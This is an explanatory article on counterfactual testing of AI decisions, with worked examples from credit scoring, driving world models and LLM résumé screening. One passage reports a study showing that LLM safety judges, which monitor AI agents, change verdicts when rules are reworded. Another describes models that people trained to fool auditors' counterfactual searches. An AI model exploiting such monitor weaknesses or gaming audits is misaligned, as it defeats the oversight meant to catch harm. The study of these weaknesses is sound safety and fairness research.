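# Counterfactual tests of AI decisions and their use in retraining

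## What a counterfactual test of an AI decision is

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular past case if one stated thing had been different. In a counterfactual test of an AI system, an investigator takes a decision the system made in actual use, changes one thing, and works out what would have followed. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the investigator might ask whether it would have refused the same applicant with a slightly higher income. If a driverless taxi brakes late and hits the car in front, the investigator might ask whether earlier braking would have prevented the collision, and whether a careful human driver would have avoided it. The investigator cannot answer such questions from an accuracy figure, because it averages over thousands of cases and the dispute is usually about one. Developers can also use the same comparisons to retrain the system,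 which is a separate task from testing it.

### The input, the action and the decision-maker

The decision-maker is the deployed system whose choices the investigator tests, together with any rules or people that act with it. When a bank decides on loans, for example, the decision-maker includes the credit model, the cut-off score the bank applies to the model's output, and the clerk who can override both. A test of the model alone can miss what applicants experience.

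A decision-maker's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | x) to each possible action a in each situation x. For a scorecard with a fixed cut-off, one action has probability 1 in every situation. Language models usually pick each next word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same request can lead to different decisions. A recorded case consists of the situation x, the action a that the policy produced, and the outcome y that followed.

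In an input test, the investigator gives the same decision-maker x′ in place of x and checks whether the action changes. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* describes a commercial tool for this. The tool searches for the smallest changes to a data point that would reverse a model's prediction, which is the method that matters most in credit scoring. Users can also make their own changes, for instance to gender or ethnicity, and set which features may vary and within what range. These limits help keep the altered cases plausible, meaning similar to cases that could really occur. For example, it would not help an applicant to learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they were 140 years old. Screening the same résumé with only the name changed is also an input test. So is the comparison behind training language models on matched pairs, which are two versions of a text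 meant to differ in only one respect.

To alter the action, the investigator keeps the situation the same, replaces a with a′, and works out the new outcome. For example, the investigator might ask whether a patient with sepsis would have lived on a different treatment, or whether a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software by itself, would have fixed a bug if it had opened another file halfway through. Engineers who turn flagged robotaxi driving into training data ask a similar question when they look for the manoeuvre the car should have made.

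The remaining option is to replace the decision-maker π with another, π′, from some moment on. For example, a simulated human driver takes over from the robotaxi before a collision, or a new language model answers in conversations that real users had with an old one.

Input tests are easy, because the investigator can run the model again on x′ and see the decision. The outcome of an action that nobody took is harder to determine, because it depends on patients, other drivers or computer networks. Someone has to model or simulate these or, in the case of software, restore them to an earlier state.

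Any test that rewrites a course of events also needs a branch point, the moment at which the imagined history departs from the recorded one. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to show where to put it. A customer sues a delivery robot for taking an hour-long route when a 15-minute one existed. The robot replies that a complete simulation of its station, robot included, can never show the short route, because its program does not choose that route. The robot is correct about this, but the judge accepts the customer's simulation, which starts at the launch and leaves the robot out. Similarly, an investigator who wants to know where another action would have led has to put the branch point just after the decision-maker has computed its choice, then set the action by hand. When the test replaces the decision-maker, the branch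 point is the moment of handover, and its timing can determine the result. For example, a simulated driver given control half a second before an impact may be unable to avoid it, but with ten seconds may never come near the other car.

### Pearl's three steps

The standard recipe for computing a counterfactual comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a structural model, a set of equations that fix each variable by way of the others and of background conditions U that the model leaves unexplained. The recipe has three steps:

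1. Abduction: use everything that happened, the evidence e, to update the probability of the background conditions from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: remove the equation that normally sets the variable in question and put the imagined value in its place.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the changed model and the updated background conditions.

Put less formally, the investigator infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, makes the change, and predicts the result.

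*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an example in which a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and independent fair coins determine whether each is present. Suppose there is no fire, and we want the probability that there would have been one if somebody had struck a match. The coins allow four equally likely combinations, and the absence of fire rules out the one with both oxygen and a match. Oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so the probability is 1/3. An experiment in which someone strikes matches in random rooms would produce a fire half the time. If a single coin determines both oxygen and match, the experiment still gives 1/2, but the counterfactual probability drops to zero, because a room without a fire must also lack oxygen.

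A counterfactual answer can differ completely from an experimental one. In another of Pearl's examples, a player bets on a fair coin. Experiments will show that guessing heads rather than tails does not change the chance of winning, but a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost. The difference comes entirely from abduction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the same procedure, with no evidence used in that step, answers a question about interventions in general.

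Experiments have the large advantage that people can carry them out. A doctor can't treat the same patient both with and without a drug, so Pearl says that no experiment can measure what fraction of recovered patients recovered because of treatment. The counterfactual answer has to rely on a model, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answer depends strongly on the model's details. In medicine, the data may not be enough to determine the answer.

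For a language model, the hidden circumstances are the random draws used to choose each word. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer which draws could have produced a recorded sentence, then reuse them in an altered model to generate the counterfactual sentence. Fresh samples from the altered model would use new draws, so they would not be tied to the recorded sentence in this way. The method still needs an assumption about how the draws enter the computation, because two accounts of the sampling can predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply different counterfactuals.

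Skipping abduction causes measurable errors, at least in simulation. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see next. In a typical case, a car emerges from a side street, and the network has to predict what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle carrying it had accelerated. The usual procedure gives the network the new trajectory and the video up to the point where that trajectory begins, but not the rest of the recording. Nothing in the early frames reveals the other car, so the network tends to generate an empty street. That is a reasonable forecast from those frames, but it is wrong for this drive because the other car was there.

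The researchers needed correct answers for comparison, so they used a simulator that could replay the same world with only the vehicle's own motion changed. They built 186 cases and scored the videos from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the video matches the replay). The usual procedure averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the network and the measure of similarity. When Zhang and colleagues carried evidence from the rest of the recording into the new camera view, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. However, the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, and the predicted stretch lasted one second, too short for anyone to react to the changed driving. Over ten seconds, other drivers would react, and it is much less clear what replaying the same world should mean in that case.

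Keeping the background fixed is a convention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the usual method as holding the background conditions constant and modifying a causal law. Another method is to keep the laws and suppose that something earlier was different. An auditor who raises the income on a loan application and leaves the job title alone follows the usual method. Another auditor might reason that a higher income would probably have come with a different job, change both, and get a different decision from the one the first auditor got.

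### Two meanings of robustness

Calling an AI decision robust can mean that the decision stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new name on a résumé. It can also mean that the outcome stays acceptable under changes that might occur, such as rain or a pedestrian stepping out a second later. A decision can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, a car that holds its speed in every variation of a scene makes a stable decision but will sooner or later hit someone. To keep the outcome acceptable, the car has to change its decision and brake, swerve or wait as the scene requires.

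The flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the investigator makes the stated alteration, measures only the stability of the decision. It also means little without the size of the alteration. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore computes it separately for each strength s:

FR(s) = (cases altered at strength s in which the answer changed) / (all cases altered at strength s)

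A system that changes 5% of its decisions when someone replaces one word with a synonym is far more fragile than one that changes 5% when someone rewrites the page.

A low flip rate isn't always good either. Software that refuses every loan has a flip rate of zero under any alteration. A good decision must change when a relevant fact changes, so a proper test needs some alterations that should change the decision and some that shouldn't. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) built such a test for safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Safety judges are language models that read a record of an AI agent's behaviour and a written set of safety rules (the "policy" in the title), then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. Some alterations reworded the rules, and three human annotators had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Others moved the threshold from strict to lenient. A judge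 that ignored the rules would pass the rewording test but fail the threshold test.

Switching to lenient rules changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts from the four small models in the main study, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe. Rewording the rules also changed verdicts, by up to 9.1 percentage points more than chance variation would explain. That largest effect came from just moving the exceptions to the front of the document. The figures suggest that the judges respond several times more strongly to the threshold than to the wording, though they should not respond to the wording at all. This is a milder finding than the one Weng and colleagues draw, which is that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

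### The rerun baseline

To judge whether decisions change more than chance variation would explain, the investigator needs a rerun baseline, which is the share of decisions that change when they run the same case again unaltered.

Suppose an investigator reruns 1,000 past decisions made by a system with some randomness in it. With nothing altered, 60 come out differently, a baseline of 6%. When she alters one detail in each case, 90 come out differently, a flip rate of 9%. Only the excess of 3 percentage points is evidence that the detail matters, and nobody can tell which 30 of the 90 flips it accounts for. The excess is uncertain by roughly 2.3 points either way at this sample size. With 100 cases the margin would be about 7 points, so a difference of 9 flips to 6 could easily be due to chance.

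Correcting for the rerun baseline can reverse a ranking of judges. In the study by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini looked like the least stable judge because it changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewording. But its rerun baseline was 6.8%, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and the average excess over that baseline for rewordings that kept the meaning was 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed steadier, but it had a baseline of 0.7% and an excess of 3.6 points, so the wording of the rules had a clearer effect on its verdicts.

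Baselines vary too much between systems to use one system's baseline for another. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs, but the count for single models ranged from 0 to 32. When the alteration replaces the decision-maker, chance in how developers prepare the system also matters. In *AutoOnboarder* (2026), the process that prepares an agent for a form-filling job was repeated three times, and the agent submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid forms. Some effects are so large that the baseline barely affects the conclusion. On medical triage choices, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) finds an average shift of 15.0 points under an added influence, against 1.1 points between identical runs.

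Subtracting the baseline has a blind spot, which a little algebra exposes. Suppose a system approves a given case with probability p, and with probability p′ after the alteration. Two unaltered runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). An unaltered and an altered run disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). The difference between these is

excess = (p′ − p)(1 − 2p)

When the original chance of approval, p, is 0.5, the excess flip rate is zero however strong the effect. If the alteration raises the chance of approval from 60% to 90%, the flip rate falls from 48% to 42%, because the answers become more consistent. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, avoid the problem by sampling many answers before and after the change and comparing the two distributions. For a yes-or-no decision, this means comparing approval rates,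 which would show the 30-point rise. The method requires many more runs per case.

### Measuring a system and changing it

A counterfactual test leaves the system unchanged, but retraining turns the comparison into a training signal, which is any label, reward or comparison that engineers use to change a model's parameters. Errors in the comparison can then affect the system's behavior. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses replayed software tasks to reward coding agents, and its experiments include replays with deliberate random errors. Performance declined gradually as the errors grew more frequent, and averaging two counterfactual samples instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Averaging cannot in general remove a systematic error. If the simulated drivers in a robotaxi test always brake sooner than real ones, every comparison errs in the same direction. A reader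 could find that flaw in a test report, but retraining on the comparisons would make it part of how the car drives.

A training signal that penalises every flip in the decision favours a model that ignores its input, so retraining also needs cases in which the decision should change. Once engineers have trained a résumé screener on swapped names, a low flip rate on swapped names is weak evidence that it treats applicants fairly. They have to test it with alterations they did not use in training.

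Retraining can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data used to train it or its successor. Engineers usually retrain on logged data, which records past situations, the actions taken and their outcomes, but not the outcomes of the actions not taken. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Its next model is trained only on people who got loans and may well refuse applicants like her again, and the bank will still have no data showing whether those refusals were mistakes. A counterfactual estimate of how she would have repaid could break the loop, but an estimate that rests on the old model's assumptions would reinforce it.

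## Credit scoring and the smallest change that reverses a refusal

When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant will probably want to know what would have got it approved. The bank can answer with an input test, by looking for the closest version of the application that the model would have accepted. Computer scientists call the result a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search its standard form. Write x for the application, x′ for an altered version, f for the model and y′ for the decision the applicant wants. The task is to

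minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures how far apart the two applications are. In practice Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into the quantity to be minimised:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises any gap between the model's output and the desired one. The computer solves for x′, then raises the weight λ and solves again until the gap is small enough.

For example, suppose a bank approves a loan if

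0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt ≥ 1

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 and gets a refusal. Another 4 of income would add the missing 0.2, and so would 2 less debt. Which of these is the smaller change depends on d. If d simply adds up the amounts, the answer is to pay off 2 of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that quantity, its median absolute deviation (MAD):

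d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the extra income counts as a change of 4/10 = 0.4 and the repayment as 2/4 = 0.5, so the advice switches to raising income. Using straight-line distance on the raw amounts would instead lead to advice to raise income by 0.8 and cut debt by 1.6. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce advice that alters only a few things, which makes it easier to explain and follow.

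### Changes an applicant could make

The formula can produce impossible advice. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With straight-line distance, the search returned a race value of 0.3 for one student, although the variable can only be 0 or 1. After the researchers restricted race to those two values, the search returned a target grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. That is about twice the top of the usual American scale. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each variable, the target fell to 2.9, and the search returned a much higher exam score instead.

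Later work added explicit demands. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, distinguish three. Feasible advice respects cause and effect, so it can't give someone a master's degree without making them older. Actionable advice is something this particular person could do: earning another $10,000 a year may be easy for a rich applicant and out of reach for a poor one. Sparse advice changes only a few features. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, build two of these demands into the search:

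minimise Σ |x′_k − x_k| + λ × (number of features changed), subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ − x ∈ P

P is a list of permitted changes. Age may rise but not fall, for instance, and an applicant can't alter the exchange rate.

Advice can satisfy P and still be implausible, because P treats each feature separately. A 25-year-old may reasonably have a large income, a long credit history or three mortgages, but hardly anyone that age has all of them. Loan advice is plausible if an applicant who follows it ends up with a profile like those of people who have repaid.

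### What the distance to the boundary shows

The applications that score exactly 1 in the example form the model's decision boundary. An application's distance from it measures how stable the decision is. A mistake of 2 in the recorded debt would be enough to reverse our applicant's refusal. Someone with the same income and a debt of 18 scores 0.2 and would need to owe 8 less, so the same mistake wouldn't reverse their refusal. A scorecard gives the same answer every time, so its rerun baseline is zero. The distance doesn't show whether the refusal was right, because a bank can refuse a reliable borrower by a wide margin.

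The distance to the boundary is harder to establish for a neural network. A reversal found by the search sets an upper limit on the distance, but the search may have missed a closer one. Virgolin and Fracaros point out that no finite number of trial points can rule out pockets of refusals scattered among the approvals, unless something is known about how smooth the model is.

The smallest change that reverses a refusal may also reveal a defect in the model. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, yet an image classifier will put it in a different class. Wachter and colleagues note that finding such an image, called an adversarial example, is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Their informal explanation is that the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. A credit model may have similar weak spots, where a few odd changes that would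 not appear in any real customer's data turn a refusal into an approval. A search for the smallest change will tend to find these weak spots because they are close to the applicant's actual data. The short distance then shows that the model is fragile, and it would be wrong to tell the applicant that she nearly qualified.

Even plausible advice can easily fail, because the nearest reversal is on the decision boundary. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that any setback along the way leaves the applicant refused. A setback leaves her between x and x′, and if the model approved her there, that point would be a nearer reversal than x′. Our applicant might plan to cut her debt from 12 to 10 but only get to 10.5, which scores 0.95, so the model would still refuse her.

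Their remedy is to add the worst likely setback to the cost before choosing the advice. Suppose the loss of overtime could reduce the applicant's extra income by 2, while her repayments could fall short by 0.2 at most. On the MAD scale, the income route now costs 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the debt route 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so paying off debt becomes the better plan. She can always make up a repayment shortfall later, but a change in something she was advised to leave alone can do permanent damage, for example if inflation rises so much that the bank stops making that kind of loan.

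Virgolin and Fracaros tested this on five public data sets, one of them with 1,000 German credit records, using random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks. For each feature, they set how far it might drift by accident, such as savings ending up 10% above or below the plan. On the credit data, a search that ignored such accidents produced the same advice as one that allowed for them in about 27% of cases for random forests and 6% for neural networks. When accidents did happen, people following advice that ignored them typically needed 5 to 10 times the planned effort, and over 100 times on a data set about income. When nothing went wrong, advice that allowed for accidents took between 1 and 7 times as much effort as advice that ignored them.

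These multiples are rough, because the researchers themselves chose the size of the accidents and treated the features as independent. The credit data were also an exception to one of their findings. Their method for protecting the features that the advice leaves alone, which samples random points nearby, didn't help on these data and sometimes did harm. They suspect this is because the models' boundary there is not smooth.

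### Models built to mislead the search

A dishonest lender could exploit the search's weaknesses. Auditors sometimes compare how much men and women would have to change to get a loan, and treat similar amounts as a sign of fairness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that pass this check while giving one group a much easier way to get approved.

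Most search methods start at the real application and move step by step in whichever direction improves the formula's value, stopping when no small step helps. They can therefore stop at a reversal far from the nearest one. Slack and colleagues trained the model together with a small fixed alteration, δ. The search ends at a reversal that requires large changes when it starts from an unaltered application, for both men and women. If δ is first added to a man's application, the search finds a reversal that requires only small changes. In their illustration, δ changes the man's age by half a year.

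On the German credit data, the widely used search tool DiCE found that the change needed to reverse a refusal had an average size of 6.31 for women and 6.81 for men, which would look fair to an auditor. With δ added, the men's average fell to 3.38. The model was as accurate as an ordinary one. The effect was far larger on data about crime in American communities, where the size of the change needed fell by a factor of 20 for one search method, perhaps because those data have 99 numerical features the model can use and the credit data have only 7.

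Wachter and colleagues recommended starting the search from several random points, but this is only a partial defence. On the crime data, a model trained to get around random starts still cut the size of the change the search found by a factor of 4.3. Adding random noise to the application before the search reduced that factor to 1.2. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped, though the smaller model was less accurate. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tried it only on neural networks. The attack could not work on the two-variable scorecard above, because anyone can calculate the nearest reversal by hand.

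### Retraining a model on its own counterfactuals

If the nearest reversals are implausible because of how the model works, a better search will only hide the problem, and the remedy is to change the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by generating counterfactuals during training and using them as a training signal. In each round the computer picks some training cases, chooses a different class as the target for each, and searches for an altered case x′ that the model would put in that class. It also picks a real case x⁺ from the target class. For a refused applicant, x′ is an altered application that the model would approve, and x⁺ is the record of someone who actually repaid. Training then minimises a sum of four terms:

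classification loss + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × ridge penalty

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the training data.

The divergence is s(x′) − s(x⁺), where x′ is the altered case, x⁺ is the real one, and s is the model's raw score for the target class, before conversion to a probability. If an altered application scores 3 and a real repaid loan scores 2, the divergence is 1, and training will push the first score down and the second up. This makes the model less likely to approve altered applications that don't resemble those of real borrowers. As the altered cases become more realistic, the two pushes start to cancel out.

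The search for x′ produces intermediate versions of the application, including some in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount ε. The adversarial loss takes the most altered of these and penalises the model unless it still gives the original answer. These adversarial examples require almost no extra computation, since the search produces them anyway.

The ridge penalty is the average of s(x⁺)² + s(x′)². Without it, the model could keep reducing the divergence by making its raw scores more and more extreme.

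If applicants can't change a feature such as age, the procedure copies the altered applicant's age into the real borrower's record before comparing the two, so a difference in age no longer counts as implausible. The model then has to distinguish real from invented profiles by other features, and should come to rely less on age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this reliance decreases for linear models under certain assumptions about the data.

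They compared the method with ordinary training of a small neural network on nine data sets. Four were synthetic, four were tables of real records (census incomes, California house prices and two sets of credit data), and one contained handwritten digits. Their headline figure, a cut in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from a synthetic data set of concentric circles. The table gives the results for the two credit data sets, which cover credit card defaults and borrowers in financial difficulty (*Give Me Some Credit*).

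| Effect of counterfactual training | Credit card defaults | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from altered cases to real ones in the target class | down 10% | down 11% |
| Difference between the two groups' overall distributions | down 50% | down 25% |
| Cost of a reversal when age is fixed | up 18% | down 66% |
| Model's sensitivity to age | from 0.20 to 0.00 | from 0.16 to 0.71 |
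| Share of searches that found a reversal | from 100% to 72% | from 100% to 94% |

Plausibility improved on both data sets, but protecting age, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to it, gave contradictory results. On the credit default data, the model stopped using age, and reversing a refusal required larger changes. On the other data set, the model became more sensitive to age, and much smaller changes were enough to reverse a refusal. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that this data set may violate the assumptions of their proof, or that their sensitivity measure may not suit it.

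The last row matters for applicants because, on the default data, the search failed for 28% of cases after counterfactual training. People in that position would get no advice. The figures for size of change and plausibility cover only the reversals that the search found. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would find more, and that some of the lost reversals required so little change only because they were adversarial.

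The gains in adversarial robustness were more consistent. The researchers attacked the models with changes of up to 0.1 per input, designed to cause errors. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero, while the retrained networks held up well. Retraining had little effect on accuracy on unaltered data except on *Give Me Some Credit*, where accuracy dropped substantially. The researchers took this drop as a sign that the ordinary model had relied on meaningless patterns for part of its accuracy.

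Altmeyer and colleagues removed the divergence and the adversarial loss one at a time to measure the effect of each. Either one alone improved both plausibility and robustness, and the two together gave the most consistent results. The divergence affected plausibility more, but it also had twice the weight of the adversarial loss. On the two credit data sets, the full method was no better for plausibility than a partial one, but it was the most robust to attack. A lender that cared only about plausible advice might therefore do as well with a simpler method, since using the adversarial loss alone is a form of adversarial training, which is well established. The results also depended on the search method, and one that relies on a separate model of the data sometimes increased implausibility.

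None of these tests shows whether people who follow the advice would repay their loans. An altered application may look like those of past borrowers who repaid, but the applicant may have reached that profile differently, for instance by borrowing from a relative to pay off a credit card.

### Advice that expires

The search assumes that the model will stay the same, but banks retrain their models as new data arrive. Suppose our applicant pays off 2 of debt over a year and applies again with a score of 1.0. If retraining has meanwhile raised the threshold to 1.1, the bank refuses her again, though she did what it told her to do. She has to pay off another 1. Ferrario and Loi call this an unfortunate counterfactual event, and they argue that a series of such events would damage people's trust in lenders.

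The bank could leave a margin in its advice. If it had told her to aim for 1.1, she would have paid off 3 at the start and got the loan. But everyone would then have to pay off more, including those who reapply before the model changes, and the bank can't know how large a margin the next model will require. The adversarial term in counterfactual training doesn't solve the problem either, because it only keeps one model's answer steady when the application changes slightly. Here the model changed after she and the bank had agreed on what her application needed.

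Wachter and colleagues proposed that the lender agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the terms stated in its advice within a certain period. This protects the applicant, but the bank may have to lend to people whom its current model rates as too risky. Ferrario and Loi note that nobody had worked out how such contracts would operate for a company advising hundreds of customers every few months.

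Their own proposal uses the record of all the advice the bank gave before retraining. The simplest way to use it would be to add every profile that the bank advised applicants to reach to the training data, marked as an approval. The new model would then tend to approve applicants who had followed the old advice, but the bank would be training it on approvals it had promised, without evidence that people with those profiles repay their loans.

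### When many applicants follow the advice

Suppose many refused applicants pay off just enough debt to score 1.0, and the bank adds them to its data as good borrowers. The data will then contain a cluster of approvals right on the old boundary, and the retrained model may move the boundary towards the people it used to refuse. If it does, the next applicants need a smaller change, and over several rounds the bank comes to lend to people it would once have considered too risky.

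*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated this process over 50 rounds. In each round, 5% of the people the model still refused received advice and followed it exactly, and the researchers then retrained the model. On a synthetic data set with overlapping classes, accuracy on new cases (measured by the F-score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) fell by around 5 to 10 percentage points even with the least damaging search methods. By the end, some retrained models classified nearly 25% of individuals differently from the original models, and these could include people who had never received advice. Most of the same effects appeared in the real data sets, to varying degrees. Search methods that aim for plausible advice generally caused smaller shifts than the original method of Wachter and colleagues.

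The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Everyone who got advice followed it, most of the refused population got advice at some point, and no new applicants arrived to dilute the effect. It also counted everyone who complied as a good borrower. A real bank would eventually see who repaid, and if advised applicants defaulted more often than others, retraining would tighten the standard instead. Later applicants who had followed the old advice would then get the second refusal described above. A test on a single application can't detect either feedback loop, because it holds the model and all the other applicants fixed.

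Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers such feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging the creditworthiness of individuals. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it a few days before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to credit scoring and the second to AI built into regulated products.

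The wording clearly covers a model that updates itself while in use, but it may not cover one that a bank retrains twice a year and installs each time as a fixed scorecard. The bank could argue that no single version continues to learn, even though applicants' responses to one version become training data for the next.

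## Résumé screening with only the name changed

Counterfactual tests can show a refused borrower which change would reverse a bank's decision. Auditors also use them to look for discrimination, by changing a detail that should not affect the decision. Economists have long tested human employers this way, sending out invented résumés that are identical except for the name and counting the replies. In an American experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, résumés with names associated with White people drew 50% more callbacks than those with names associated with Black people.

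Researchers now run the same test on language models that screen applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

### How the audit works

The auditor starts with a set of résumés, either invented ones or real ones with the names removed. She makes a matched pair from each résumé by putting a name that signals the first group on one copy and a name that signals the second on another. She needs many names because a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for instance, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

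She then gives the model one copy at a time, along with the job, and asks whether to interview the candidate. After many such runs she counts the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets an interview, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs, then

gap in interview rates = (b − c) / n

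flip rate = (b + c) / n

Gao and colleagues ran this audit on 14 models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job postings, with four pairs per posting, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Only the White-named candidate got an interview | Only the Black-named candidate did | Gap in interview rates | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
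| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for White names | 5.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 points for Black names | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 0.14 points for Black names | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 0.67 points for Black names | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b interviewed the two groups at almost the same average rate, but its decisions differed in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo, which has a clear gap in average rates. GPT-oss-120b interviewed only 13% of candidates, so roughly 45% of its interviews went to candidates whose résumé it rejected under the other name. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues warn in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that an average effect of zero is compatible with strong discrimination against half of the individuals and in favour of the other half.

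Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and a rerun baseline is needed to tell how many. Gao and colleagues don't report one because they used the least random setting and treated each answer as fixed. That assumption is risky for GPT-5.4-mini, because its flip rate here is barely above the rerun baseline that Weng and colleagues measured for it on safety cases.

The gap is less vulnerable to this problem, since chance reversals should fall equally on both sides. Gao and colleagues check whether the two sides differ by more than chance with McNemar's test, which computes

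(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference on average, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. The statistic is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b.

### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate was enough to close the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this holds when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. They took just over 100 real information technology résumés and varied the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet) and four whose internal workings researchers can inspect (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

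Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder of the law, another a long statement of fairness principles. A third explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In the simple setting, the gaps between Black and White candidates were small. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some runs they also told the model that over 200 people had applied and that it should accept only the top 10%.

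When the prompt included details about Meta, the average gap was 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini and 6.6 for GPT-4o, all in favour of Black candidates. The models also tended to favour women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Text from General Motors and Palantir led to gaps in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about as large after they deleted it.

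The next table shows results for the four open models, averaged over the four instructions. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, positive where Black candidates did better, followed by the share of all candidates that the model chose to interview. The last column gives the results for models that Karvonen and Marks edited internally.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with Meta's details | Same prompt, edited model |
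|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 (87%) | 11.6 (40%) | −0.6 (33%) |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 (86%) | 10.3 (54%) | 0.2 (67%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 (93%) | 3.8 (83%) | 0.5 (87%) |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 (95%) | 2.1 (80%) | −0.5 (79%) |

Karvonen and Marks describe all four models as substantially biased in the realistic setting, which seems too strong for Gemma-2. Differences in interview rates may partly explain the gaps, though they don't discuss this. A model that interviews 95% of candidates has little room to treat two groups differently, and the largest gaps appeared in the two models whose interview rates fell most. But interview rates can't fully explain the gaps. In the simple setting, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed 79% of candidates under one instruction, with a gap of 0.5 points. With Meta's details and a different instruction, it interviewed 82%, with a gap of 7.5 points.

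Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering reduced the gap, but adding the demand for selectivity widened it again for Gemini (from 0.1 to 7.4 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 2.4 to 7.8). GPT-4o's gap changed little, from 3.9 to 4.6.

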